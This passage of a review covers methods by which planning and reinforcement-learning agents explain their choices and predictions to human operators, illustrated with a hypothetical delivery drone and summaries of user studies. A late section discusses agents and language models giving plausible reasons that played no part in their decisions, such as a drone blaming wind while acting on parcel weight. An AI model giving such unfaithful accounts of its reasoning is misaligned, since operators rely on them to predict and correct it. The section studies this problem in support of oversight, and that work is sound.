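*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a planner that gives this kind of answer. For each objective, such as travel time or expected collisions, the planner looks for another plan that does better on that objective while giving up as little as possible on the others. It then fills in a template, which for the drone might read: "I could remove a 5% risk of losing the drone by charging first. However, this would take 3 more steps. I decided not to do that because the lower risk is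 not worth the delay." For objectives with no natural unit, the planner counts events, reporting for instance that a robot will be "somewhat intrusive" at two locations.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations by asking people to judge whether a robot's route was the best available for a given set of preferences. The explanations significantly improved the accuracy of these judgements and people's confidence in them. The drone's operator has to make a similar judgement about whether the plan suits the operator as well as the agent.

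### Steps the agent cannot avoid

*A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to select the steps that an agent can rarely bypass. For each state on the agent's best route, a program simulates some random actions and then lets the agent follow its policy again. The state's importance is the share of trials in which the agent has to come back through it to reach the goal. In a small maze, the agent had to pick up a key, go through a door and reach a goal square. Importance was high around those three events on the best route, which took about 20 steps.

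The program also tries to leave out what the user already knows. The user supplies the actions they would have expected, and the program simulates them and mentions the first important step those actions miss. If the user was wrong about the location of the door, the program would mention the door and not the key.

In an experiment with 60 people, explanations made of important steps got higher ratings than explanations made of random steps from the same route. Overall ratings correlated much more strongly with whether people felt able to predict the route (0.74) than with whether they found the explanation succinct (0.08). Among people who felt able to predict the route, those who also found the explanation succinct rated it higher overall (4.07 out of 5, compared with 3.23). Among the rest, succinctness made no significant difference. Shortening an explanation seems to help only if people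 still feel able to predict the route from it.

An explanation based on this measure would never mention the loss of the delivery drone, because the measure considers only states on the way to the goal. The measure would also fail on the successful flights, because the drone can't return to a leg it has already flown and every state would therefore have an importance of zero. Sakai and colleagues recognise the same problem on highways, where a car that misses its exit can't easily go back, and suggest using the change in expected reward there instead.

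### Information that would change a decision

An outcome can matter greatly to the agent's plan without affecting what the operator does next. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, base their measure on the operator's decision. They developed it in the 1990s for flight engineers at NASA Mission Control, who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines on crowded screens. Continuing to fire a faulty engine could destroy the Shuttle, but stopping it too soon could force the crew to ditch in the ocean.

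The expected value of revealed information compares the action an expert would choose with a piece of information and the action the expert would choose without it:

Value = EU(action chosen with the information) − EU(action chosen without it)

EU is expected utility, the average score of an action. The system calculates both terms from all the evidence it has. Information that would not change the action has a value of zero.

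Suppose the drone's operator has to approve the direct route or order the detour, and doesn't know about the headwinds. The direct route then seems to be worth 10 − 4 = 6 points, compared with 3 for the detour, so the operator approves it. The value of mentioning the 5.23% risk depends on how the operator scores a loss:

| Operator's score for a loss | True value of the direct route | Choice after hearing the risk | Value of mentioning it |
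|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 3.385 | Direct | 0 |
| −50 | 2.862 | Charger | 0.138 |
| −200 | −4.98 | Charger | 7.98 |

If the drone used its own score of −40 in this calculation, mentioning the risk would have no calculated value, and the drone would not mention it, even to the operator in the last row. The measure therefore works only if the system has accurate information about the operator's priorities. It also counts only the decisions that the designer has listed. An operator who would approve the direct route anyway might still want to prepare a spare drone, or might be held responsible for the loss afterwards.

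Reading takes time, so Horvitz and Barry subtract the loss caused by the delay. If the drone's operator loses 1 point per step of waiting, a warning that delays the launch by a fifth of a step loses 0.2 points, more than the 0.138 points it is worth to the operator in the middle row. Horvitz and Barry also modelled what a trainee would believe and do after seeing the data, using models that expert trainers built by removing the finer distinctions from the expert model. A prototype of the Mission Control system used the measure to highlight important data in colour, and engineers could call up anything else by hand. Experts and trainees liked the system, but Horvitz and Barry report no measurements of whether the highlighting improved decisions.

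### Showing what the alternative would lead to

The agent can also let the operator watch the difference between two actions. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, present COViz, which shows a simulated car on a highway together with a red outline of where it would have gone. To draw the outline, the program makes the car take its second-best action once and then follow its usual policy for 7 steps. From 200 simulated drives, it picks the moments where the two futures end in the most different states:

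Importance = |V(state after the chosen action) − V(state after the alternative)|

V is the agent's estimate of future reward from a state, here the last state in each clip. Amitai and colleagues first tried comparing the values of the two actions at the moment of choice, but this method selected moments after which the car quickly returned to its original path, and the clips looked almost identical.

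They tested the clips on people who had to work out the priorities of three driving agents, choosing between pairs such as high speed and changing lanes. The three types of explanation were COViz clips, bar charts of the decomposed reward, and both together. In the first study, each of the 115 participants saw one type of explanation or plain clips. In the second, each of the 49 participants saw all three types.

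| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clips | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward charts | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward charts | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone, and people who saw only one explanation got most of the comparisons wrong. However, 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked COViz first. One participant called the combination "too confusing". Asking operators which display they like could therefore lead a designer to choose the less useful one.

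Adding video may not always help. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that, in a similar task with highway driving and Pac-Man, charts plus clips of the agent's behaviour did no better than charts alone. Those clips did not show an alternative, which may explain why the two papers' results differ, but neither paper compared the displays directly.

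For the delivery drone, a pair of clips would have the same weakness as a single most probable path, because both clips would usually end in a delivery. The display would also need a clip of a loss, labelled with its probability.

### Contrastive answers from belief-desire-intention agents

An agent that answers in words can use the foil to decide what to leave out. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, does this for belief-desire-intention agents, the type that Hübner and colleagues studied. The full explanation of an action lists the goals behind it, the beliefs that made it possible and the preferences that favoured it. When the question is "Why X instead of F?", the method removes the goals and conditions that X and F share. It also removes the conditions of earlier actions, which the questioner takes for granted.

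In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it didn't borrow someone else's card, the answer keeps only two parts, that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use it. If the user doesn't name an alternative (a "foil"), the method keeps every part that is relevant to at least one possible foil. In 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length once the full explanation had more than 10 parts.

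Winikoff then tested the answers on people, who read about three situations with a robot making pancakes and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive ones and one received none. Winikoff kept 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
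| Trust in the pancake robot (median, out of 5) | Contrastive 3.5, full 3.0 (p = 0.009) |
| Trust in the rescue drone (median, out of 5) | Contrastive 3.67, full 3.17 (p = 0.04) |
| Preferred explanation | Contrastive in two situations, full in two, no significant preference in two |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Contrastive higher than full in two situations; no explanation higher than full in two others |

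Trust was not significantly higher with either type of explanation than with none. The system acted sensibly in all six situations, so the results don't show whether contrastive answers would help people notice a mistake. The explanations gave reasons for present actions, and nobody had to predict what would happen next.

One of the situations shows how a contrastive explanation can leave out the most important fact. The rescue drone has agreed to guide a responder, but its battery is low and it heads for a charging station. The full explanation mentions the low battery. The contrastive explanation is that the drone moved "instead of charging the battery" because it was not yet at the station. It leaves out the low battery because that is a reason both for moving to the station and for charging there. Someone who expected the drone to guide the responder would want to know about the battery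 above all. Participants significantly preferred the full explanation here. Winikoff suggests that such preferences may arise because the foil is not one the user had in mind, and recommends letting users name the foil.

### Concepts missing from the agent's model

The selection methods can choose only among things that the agent represents. The delivery drone's model includes no school and no clock, so the drone cannot tell the operator whether it will pass the school before classes end, whichever measure of relevance it uses.

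Sukkerd's planner requires the designer to link each objective to a word that people use, and Sakai's method assumes that the user and the agent already describe the world using the same states. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) addresses agents whose internal states are too complex for people to read. Its method uses symbols the user understands to approximate the part of the agent's model that matters for a particular decision. The approximation may be wrong for other decisions, so the drone could not safely reuse it for a different flight.

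Another solution is to add the operator's concepts to the model. *Bridging the Human-Agent Representation Gap for Decision-Making Explanations in Autonomous Robots* (2025) describes automatic extensions that do this for certain concepts of space and time. In a qualitative study with underwater vehicles, the extensions let people use the added concepts in their questions and the system use them in its answers. People could also better express what they wanted from a mission. For the delivery drone, an extension might record whether it has crossed a river yet. This would not change how the drone flies, but it would let the operator ask, "Will it cross the river before it charges?" Other concepts also need new data. To predict whether it will pass the school in time, the drone would need a map, a timetable and a model of its speed.

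### Explaining before the operator is surprised

An operator who suspects nothing will not ask for an explanation. Krause and Vossen (2020), in *When to explain*, argue that a system that waits for direct questions misses many moments when a person needs an explanation. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, propose that agents explain unprompted before doing something the operator does not expect. In their experience, people who saw an agent suddenly change course assumed it was faulty, although it usually had a good reason.

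Modelling everything an operator expects would be difficult, so the paper lists seven common expectations and treats a likely violation of any of them as a trigger for an explanation. The examples below apply the list to the delivery drone.

| Trigger | What the operator expects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical deviation | The drone acts as it has before | It charges first on a route it usually flies direct |
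| Unusual situation | Normal procedure | It lands in a field during a hailstorm |
| Limits of human knowledge | The drone has the same information as the operator | It avoids a street where it has measured strong gusts |
| Preference violation | The drone keeps to stated preferences | It crosses an area it was told to avoid |
| Indistinguishable effects | The drone takes the obvious option | It takes the less familiar of two equally good routes |
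| Plan deviation | The drone follows its plan | It turns back halfway |
| Indirect trajectory | The drone moves towards its goal | It flies away from the customer to reach the charger |

Each trigger also indicates what to mention. When its plan changes, the agent reports the new plan and, if it has reordered existing goals, the reason for the new order. One of the paper's firefighting drones explains that it will rescue one group before another because the fire near the first group is growing faster than expected. If the drone explains this before it turns, the operator can still send a different drone.

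The evidence for this approach is thin. All four people in one study found the unprompted explanations useful. LeMasurier and colleagues (2024) provide some support from a related case. They compared robots that explained failures after they happened with robots that predicted and explained them in advance. People had more trust in the robots that predicted failures, and rated their explanations as easier to understand and more timely.

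The seven triggers concern surprising actions and could miss a surprising outcome. The direct route to the customer may look ordinary, so the drone might set off without mentioning the risk. The operator would then be surprised if the drone met a headwind on the first leg, which raises the chance of loss from 5% to 27%. By then the drone can no longer go to the charger. The operator could still warn the customer or send someone to look for the wreck, but could change the route only if warned before take-off.

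### When a robot should justify its advice

In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023) calculate what a person expects. Their robots advise a person on where to go, and the system has to decide when to add a justification, meaning an explanation intended to persuade. People get annoyed and stop paying attention if the system always justifies its advice, but they may reject good advice that looks strange if it never does.

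The system estimates how far its advice differs from what the person expects, using two quantities:

- D, the difference between the total reward the system expects from its advice and the reward the person expects from their own plan
- T, the difference between the recommended path and the path the person expects, with nearby differences counting for more

It combines them into the value of a justification:

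V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

The designer sets the four weights, and the system gives a justification when V exceeds C, the time and attention the justification takes. Because the system can't observe what the person expects, it assumes they still expect whatever it last recommended.

In the drone example, suppose that before take-off the chance of a headwind rises from 10% to 11% per leg. The best plan switches from the direct route to the charger. D is small because the expected total reward falls only from 3.385 to 3, but T is large because the path is very different. Now suppose the charger is closed and the chance of a headwind doubles to 20%. The route stays the same, so T is zero, but the chance of loss rises to 18% and the expected reward falls to about −3. In this case, only D would prompt an explanation. D can still fail to reflect an important change because it compares totals. For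 example, D would be zero if a new forecast raised the risk and cut the delay by the same number of points.

Ten graduate students watched recordings of a treasure hunt in which drones guided a player through a maze. They rated, from 1 to 5, how useful a justification would be at each point where one could appear. Justifications on every turn, 21 in all, averaged 2.34. Five at regular intervals averaged 2.74, and five timed by the formula averaged 4.16. The difference between the two sets of five suggests that timing mattered, not just the number of justifications.

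Luebbers and colleagues then tested different kinds of justification on 91 people who played the game themselves. Some saw predicted results, such as how many moves it would take to find a treasure on the new path and on the old one. Others saw the evidence behind the advice, in the form of a map showing how likely treasure was at different places. A third group received advice without justifications.

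| Measure | Predicted results | Evidence | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| How understandable and useful the justifications were (out of 7) | 4.3 | 5.2 | – |

People who saw predicted results followed the advice more often, decided faster and found more treasure, yet they trusted the system less than people who saw the evidence. Following the advice helped because the advice in this game was good. Luebbers and colleagues warn that predicted results could also lead people to accept bad advice, because a comparison of two predicted totals gives them little to question. They recommend predicted results when the robot is more competent than the person or time is short, and evidence when the person has expertise that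 the robot lacks. Their experiment did not include a robot that gave poor advice, so it did not test the second half of that recommendation.

### Before and after the mission

Much of what an operator needs to know can be explained before or after the flight, which leaves more of their attention free during it. Gervasio and colleagues have the agent explain its planning decisions before it starts, departures from the plan while it is acting, and its record of actions afterwards.

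The delivery drone should explain the trade-off between risk and delay before take-off, so the operator has time to consider whether saving 3 steps is worth a 5% chance of losing the drone. If the operator decides that a loss should count as −50, the drone can adopt that score and charge first. The operator could also specify which changes the drone should interrupt them to report, such as any forecast that raises the chance of loss above 10%.

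After the flight, the drone can give a longer account without distracting the operator, including the outcomes it left out earlier. If it went down in two headwinds, the operator can check whether it had predicted that risk and whether it told anyone. A loss that the drone predicted at 5% calls for a different response depending on whether the drone had mentioned the risk.

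## Giving reasons for a prediction

Suppose the delivery drone reports its 5% chance of loss on the direct route, and the operator asks why. The operator may be asking why the drone predicts that risk or why it accepts the risk. It predicts the risk because it has enough charge for one headwind but not for two, and it accepts the risk because its scores count the delay for charging as slightly worse than the risk.

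An operator can check a drone's reason for expecting an outcome against a weather report or a battery log, because it is a claim about the world and the drone. A reason for accepting the outcome also depends on the drone's goals, which the operator has to compare with their own priorities. An operator who gets the wrong kind of reason may miss a simple remedy. For example, "The direct route saves three steps" doesn't help an operator who could prevent most losses by fitting a slightly larger battery.

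### Causal chains from action to goal

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains an agent's actions with a graph of causes and effects. Each point on the graph is a feature of the situation, and each arrow means that one feature influences another when the agent takes a particular action. Chains of arrows end at the features that earn reward, which represent the agent's goals.

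The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine features. Building a supply depot increases the number of depots, more depots allow more soldiers, and soldiers destroy enemy units and buildings. When a user asks why the agent is building a depot, the program follows the chain of effects from the action to the goals. It reports only the start and end of the chain, because a long chain could overwhelm the user.

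To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program works out a second chain for the barracks and reports where the two chains differ. In the example, the agent has one depot, and the best number according to the causal model is three. The program answers that the agent prefers more depots because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

A designer has to draw the arrows in advance. During training, the program learns only how strong each influence is, by fitting an equation for each feature and action to the agent's experience.

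A causal chain partly answers both senses of "why". For the drone, the chain could be that charging gives it a fuller battery, which leads to a safe delivery. This explains why charging should work and what it is for, but it doesn't include probabilities or show whether the safer delivery is worth the delay.

Madumal and colleagues tested the chains on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the agent playing, asked "why" and "why not" questions, and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They got 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for "I don't know", so a person who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8.

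| Explanation | Average score (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Features that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants predicted the agent's actions significantly better with the basic causal chain than with the list of features or no explanation. The more detailed chain gave no significant improvement over either. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants did not predict whether the agent would succeed, so the study supports using causal chains to explain the part of a projection about the agent's actions, but not the part about the outcome.

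A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds the agent's later actions to the chain. The researchers first collected 240 explanations from 30 people who had watched the StarCraft agent. People most often mentioned the agent's present actions and features of the game, and next most often something the agent would do later. One participant explained that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, where one event enables a second, which causes a third. For example, water from a storm can enable ice to form, and the ice can cause an accident the next day.

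The revised method trains a neural network to predict which later action depends most on the present one. The delivery drone could then give its operator the explanation, "I am going to the charger so that I can fly all four legs in any wind." The explanation gives the purpose of the detour and forecasts the drone's next move.

In a study with 90 people, each participant played or watched three games, with a different type of explanation for each. In one game, participants had to choose actions that would help the agent build a special unit. They chose correctly 81% of the time with the new explanations, 50% with the earlier causal chains and 46% with no explanation. In the other two games, they only had to predict the agent's next action, and the new explanations were not significantly better than the earlier chains. The later action may matter most to people who must coordinate with an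 agent, since they need to know what it will require from them next.

### Shapley values

A causal chain also doesn't show how much each fact contributed to a predicted number. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, divide such numbers among the features of a situation with a method from game theory. The method imagines revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the number at the moment the method reveals that feature:

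φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier features and i) − v(earlier features)]

Here v is the prediction from the features revealed so far. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together, but none can alone. All three therefore have the same Shapley value, one third, despite their different sizes.

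Suppose half of the delivery drone's flights start with 5 units of charge and half with 6. The chance of a headwind on each leg is 10% on half of all days and 20% on the other half, regardless of the charge. Today the drone has 5 units and the chance is 20%.

| Known features | Predicted chance of loss on the direct route |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6% |
| Charge only | 11.7% |
| Wind only | 10.4% |
| Charge and wind | 18.1% |

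Revealing the low charge adds 5.1 percentage points to the predicted risk if it is revealed before the wind and 7.7 if it is revealed after, an average of 6.4. Revealing the wind adds 3.8 points if it comes first and 6.4 if it comes second, an average of 5.1. The drone could therefore explain that the usual risk is 6.6%, and that today the low charge adds 6.4 points and the wind 5.1, for a total of 18.1%.

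With this method, the credits always add up to the total being divided. Features that make the same difference get equal credit, and a feature that never makes a difference gets none. If a prediction is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits in those two. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other way of dividing the credit meets all these conditions.

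However, the credit depends on which flights the drone uses for comparison. If all of those flights started with 5 units of charge, revealing the charge would not change the prediction, so the wind would get all the credit. The operator might then not realise that one more unit of charge would cut today's risk from 18% to about 3%.

Beechey and colleagues also argue that earlier work with Shapley values often confused three things an explanation can be about:

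- Behaviour: how much a feature changes the probability that the agent takes an action.
- Outcomes: how much a feature changes what the agent achieves, by changing what it does.
- Predictions: how much a feature changes an estimate of the result, while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

They show the difference with a car that navigates by road signs, each giving a direction and a distance. The car loses 1 point for every move and earns 10 for reaching the destination. The sign at the first junction points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, but the route to the left is just as short. The sign at the second junction points left and gives a distance of 2 miles, and a wrong turn there ends the trip in failure. The table shows the credit for the direction on the sign. The distance gets the same credit in every case.

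| Explanation of | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn it takes) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (points) | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction (points) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The first sign affects which way the car turns but not how well the trip goes, because both routes are equally good. The sign also lowers the predicted score, because a car that far from its destination still has two moves to make, and each one reduces the score. An explanation of the turn would not help an operator who wanted to know why the predicted score was lower.

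A feature can even help the agent choose an action while making its predicted outcome worse. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, one clue helped the agent choose a good guess but lowered its predicted score, because the clue left two possible codes when a different clue would have left only one.

The prediction version explains why an outcome is to be expected. None of the three versions explains why the agent accepts a risk. That requires comparing what it gains and loses, as the contrast by reward type does. The amount of computation also grows quickly, because each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Beechey and colleagues describe a game of Minesweeper with 16 squares, or 65,536 combinations, as near the limit for exact values. Larger problems need approximations.

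### The reverse world model

An agent can also answer "Why didn't you do what I expected?" by showing a situation in which it would have. Saulières notes that researchers have developed relatively few explanations of this type for agents that learn by trial and error. Stein's navigating robot gives one in numbers, by reporting how its estimates would have to change for it to act as expected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents one as a picture.

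To the agent's ordinary world model (its learned simulator), the researchers add a reverse world model, which predicts the earlier state from the later one and the action between them:

Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

The explanation takes three steps:

1. The user names the action they expected.
2. The ordinary model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
3. The reverse model works back from that state to one that could have come before it, and the user sees this as a picture next to the real situation.

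The reverse model learns from the same recorded experience as the ordinary one, but in reverse order, so it tends to reproduce situations in which the agent actually took the action. If an operator asked the delivery drone why it didn't charge first, the picture might show a battery with 4 units instead of 5. With 4, a single headwind would bring the drone down, so it would have charged first.

This answer is about the agent's choice, and it describes what would make the agent choose differently rather than why it chose as it did. The operator has to spot the difference between the two pictures and work out why it matters. The method also doesn't check that the agent would choose the expected action when given the new picture.

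Singh and colleagues tested the pictures on 70 people, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game world. The recipes included odd ingredients such as lava, so participants couldn't rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the environment. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Random guessing would get both right about 6% of the time. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the agent's attempt, and 37 of the participants also saw what the agent had expected at each snapshot.

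| Change to the environment | Correct with expected states | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Necessary object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Necessary object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Necessary object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

All these differences were statistically significant. People who saw the expected states also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the others.

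The task probably suited the method unusually well. The researchers trained each agent in a single, unchanging environment so that any change would confuse it. The picture of what the agent expected therefore looked much like the original room, and it differed from the actual room mainly in the change that participants were looking for. An agent with more varied training might choose the same action in many situations, so a picture of one of them could differ from reality in ways unrelated to its choice. Singh and colleagues suggest that users could also use these explanations to control an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this.

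### AXIS: a language model that questions a simulator

A person looking for a cause might change one thing at a time and see whether the event still happens. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tests AXIS, which has a language model do this in simulated traffic using four commands. The simulator contains the road, the vehicles and a policy for each vehicle, so the other vehicles react to whatever the language model changes.

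| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| what | Reports what a vehicle is doing at a given time |
| remove | Runs the scene again without a certain vehicle |
| whatif | Runs the scene again with a vehicle making a different manoeuvre |
| add | Runs the scene again with an extra vehicle |

The process has five steps:

1. A user asks about a vehicle's action. The program turns the recorded scene into text, including manoeuvres such as "change left", and gives it to the language model with the question.
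2. The language model chooses a command.
3. The simulator carries out the command and returns the movements of the vehicles and the score of the vehicle in question.
4. The language model writes a provisional explanation.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the language model signals that it has enough information, or for at most ten rounds. It then writes the final answer.

In one example, the user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. The language model first checks what vehicle 1 was doing and finds that vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane. When the model removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. When it puts vehicle 1 back and makes vehicle 0 keep its lane, the drive is slower and less safe. Finally, it checks vehicle 2, which was only giving way. It answers that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had blocked its path and slowed it down.

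Gyevnár and colleagues base AXIS on a psychological theory that people pick causes by imagining many situations similar to the real one and choosing the factor that most reliably goes along with the event. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the alcohol, because in most similar situations a drunk driver would have crashed into something and a sober one would not have. AXIS follows the theory only roughly, since it averages about five rounds and the language model selects which changes to try.

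The results can support both kinds of reason. Removing vehicle 1 shows what the lane change depended on, and keeping vehicle 0 in its lane shows what it gained by changing lanes. For the delivery drone, a similar program could run the flight without headwinds to find out why a loss was possible, and with a charging stop to identify the drawbacks of avoiding the loss.

The researchers tested AXIS on ten traffic scenarios with up to five vehicles and up to three questions each. In five scenarios, everyone drove sensibly; in two, another vehicle behaved irrationally; and in three, a vehicle was hidden from view. Five language models answered each question with and without the simulator. A sixth, Claude 3.5, judged each answer by comparing it with an expert's explanation and rating its correctness from 1 to 5. It also tried to predict the vehicle's goal and next action from the answer.

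| Language model | Correctness, without → with AXIS | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five language models, but the judge's predictions of the next action improved for two and got worse for three. With no explanation, the judge predicted the goal correctly 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. Llama's answers without the simulator made the judge much worse at predicting the next action than giving it no explanation. The judge also rated how complete, satisfying, detailed and trustworthy the answers were, and these ratings rose for two models and fell for three. Gyevnár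 and colleagues found that the judge often marked answers down for leaving out exact times and distances, details that people might not want.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. For each question, the researchers used the explanation from whichever round the judge had rated highest, while an operator would get the last one. The differences are also small for a test of this size, with standard errors of about 10 percentage points on the predictions. No people took part, so nobody knows whether the answers would help an operator.

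AXIS worked well when everyone drove sensibly. When a vehicle behaved irrationally, the language models mostly ignored it, and they never tried making a vehicle act irrationally. They also handled hidden vehicles poorly. In one scenario, a car stops because another driver with priority has stopped, which suggests that something is coming from behind a building. The language models either missed such causes or treated all the other vehicles as hidden. Operators are most likely to need explanations in unusual situations like these.

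### Model reconciliation

Sometimes an operator expects a different future than the agent does because they have different information. If the chance of a headwind has risen to 20% but the operator still believes it is 10%, they will expect the drone to fly direct and may think the detour to charge is a mistake. The drone doesn't need to explain its reasoning at length, because the operator can see that charging is better once they have the new forecast.

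Chakraborti, Sreedharan and other researchers call this model reconciliation. Their user study, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, concerns a rescue robot in a damaged building and a commander outside with an old map. Let M be the commander's model of the robot's task, and E a set of corrections to it. The robot looks for the smallest E that makes its plan π the best one in the corrected model:

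cost of π in (M + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (M + E)

Suppose the robot takes a long way round because rubble blocks the short corridor. The building has also changed in ten other places, but the commander only needs to know about the corridor. The study compares three sets of corrections:

- Every difference between the two maps. This always works but may contain a lot of irrelevant detail.
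- Only the differences that affect actions in the plan. This shows that the robot can follow its route, but it leaves out the blocked corridor, because the robot doesn't go there. The commander would still wonder why it isn't taking the short way.
- The smallest set that makes the plan the best one. Here, that is the blocked corridor.

If a robot explains a plan with the smallest possible set of corrections, a later correction that explains a second plan may make the first one look wrong again. A robot that works with the same person for a long time may therefore have to reveal more at the start.

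In the first part of the study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on a teammate's map. Those not told to be brief mostly marked every difference, while those who had to use as little information as possible mostly chose the smallest sufficient set. Many participants thought corrections were necessary but not enough, and some added notes comparing the plan's cost with that of other routes.

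In the second part, 27 people played the commander. They saw a plan on their own map, could give up a few points for an explanation, and had to decide whether the plan was the best one or merely workable. People who asked for explanations usually decided correctly with all three sets of corrections. Most participants also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. But everyone had access to explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the corrections improved people's decisions.

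A robot can also avoid explaining by choosing the plan that the person expects, but in the study this raised the plan's cost. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while plans that already looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. A compromise with one correction had a cost of 8.5. Even when the plan looked best on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time, perhaps because they found it hard to work out the best route themselves.

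Model reconciliation mainly gives reasons for expecting an outcome, because it supplies the facts that lead to the prediction. In principle, a correction can also be about the agent's goals, such as how the drone scores a loss.

The method also requires an accurate record of what the operator believes. In the study, the software had an exact copy of the commander's map, but a real operator may have heard by radio about a blocked corridor that is missing from the software's copy. The method also assumes that the agent is right. If the agent's map is the outdated one, its explanation will lead the operator to make the same mistake.

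### Reasons that are not the agent's own

All these methods also risk convincing an operator with a reason that played no part in the agent's decision. The equations behind the StarCraft explanations, for example, describe how actions affect the game, not how the agent chooses between them. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points out that these explanations give a reason why an action would be a good idea, which may not be the reason the agent chose it.

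The follow-up method therefore takes its reasons from a decision tree that learns to imitate the agent, and keeps only those that also appear in the causal chain. The tree correctly predicted the agent's next action 97% of the time in StarCraft but only 68% of the time for a simulated walking robot. The tree's reasons cannot be the agent's when it predicts the wrong action, and they may differ from the agent's even when it predicts the right one, because the two may reach the same action in different ways.

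Shapley values can also give credit to a feature the agent ignores. The car in the road-sign example follows only the direction on each sign, yet the distance gets half the credit for its turns. At these two junctions, the distance identifies the correct turn as well as the direction does, so the calculation can't show which one the car uses. Beechey and colleagues discuss an alternative calculation that treats the features as independent and gives no credit to unused ones, but it may require testing the car on combinations that never occur, such as a sign that points right and gives a distance of 2 miles.

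A language model can produce a plausible reason without evidence. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1's explanation for one lane change was that another vehicle had moved ahead and created space. In fact, that vehicle had cut in and was slowing down to turn. The simulator makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the language model still writes the explanation. In one round of the AXIS tests, Llama removed a vehicle from the simulation that was unrelated to its earlier queries and based its whole explanation on the result.

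Operators need an agent's actual reasoning more when they ask why it made a choice than when they ask why it expects an outcome. If a drone's explanation is that two headwinds will drain the battery, the operator can check the arithmetic and find the explanation useful, even if the drone's neural network predicted the loss in some other way. But the reason given for a drone's choice has to be the one it acted on, because the operator will use it to predict what the drone will do when conditions change.

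Suppose the drone explains that it is charging first because of the wind, but it has learned to charge whenever it carries a heavy parcel. The wind drops, so the operator expects a direct flight and promises the customer an earlier delivery, but the drone still goes to the charger. Wind was a good reason to charge, so the operator had no cause to doubt the explanation. A simulation that varied the wind and the parcel's weight separately would have shown which one the drone responds to.

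## Saying how certain a prediction is

The delivery drone's 5% chance of loss accounts only for uncertainty about the wind. It assumes that the battery holds 5 units, that the chance of a headwind is 10% on each leg, and that nobody gets in the way. An operator who hears only "5%" can't tell which uncertainties the figure includes.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

| Source | Example | Does a count of rollouts include it? |
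|---|---|---|
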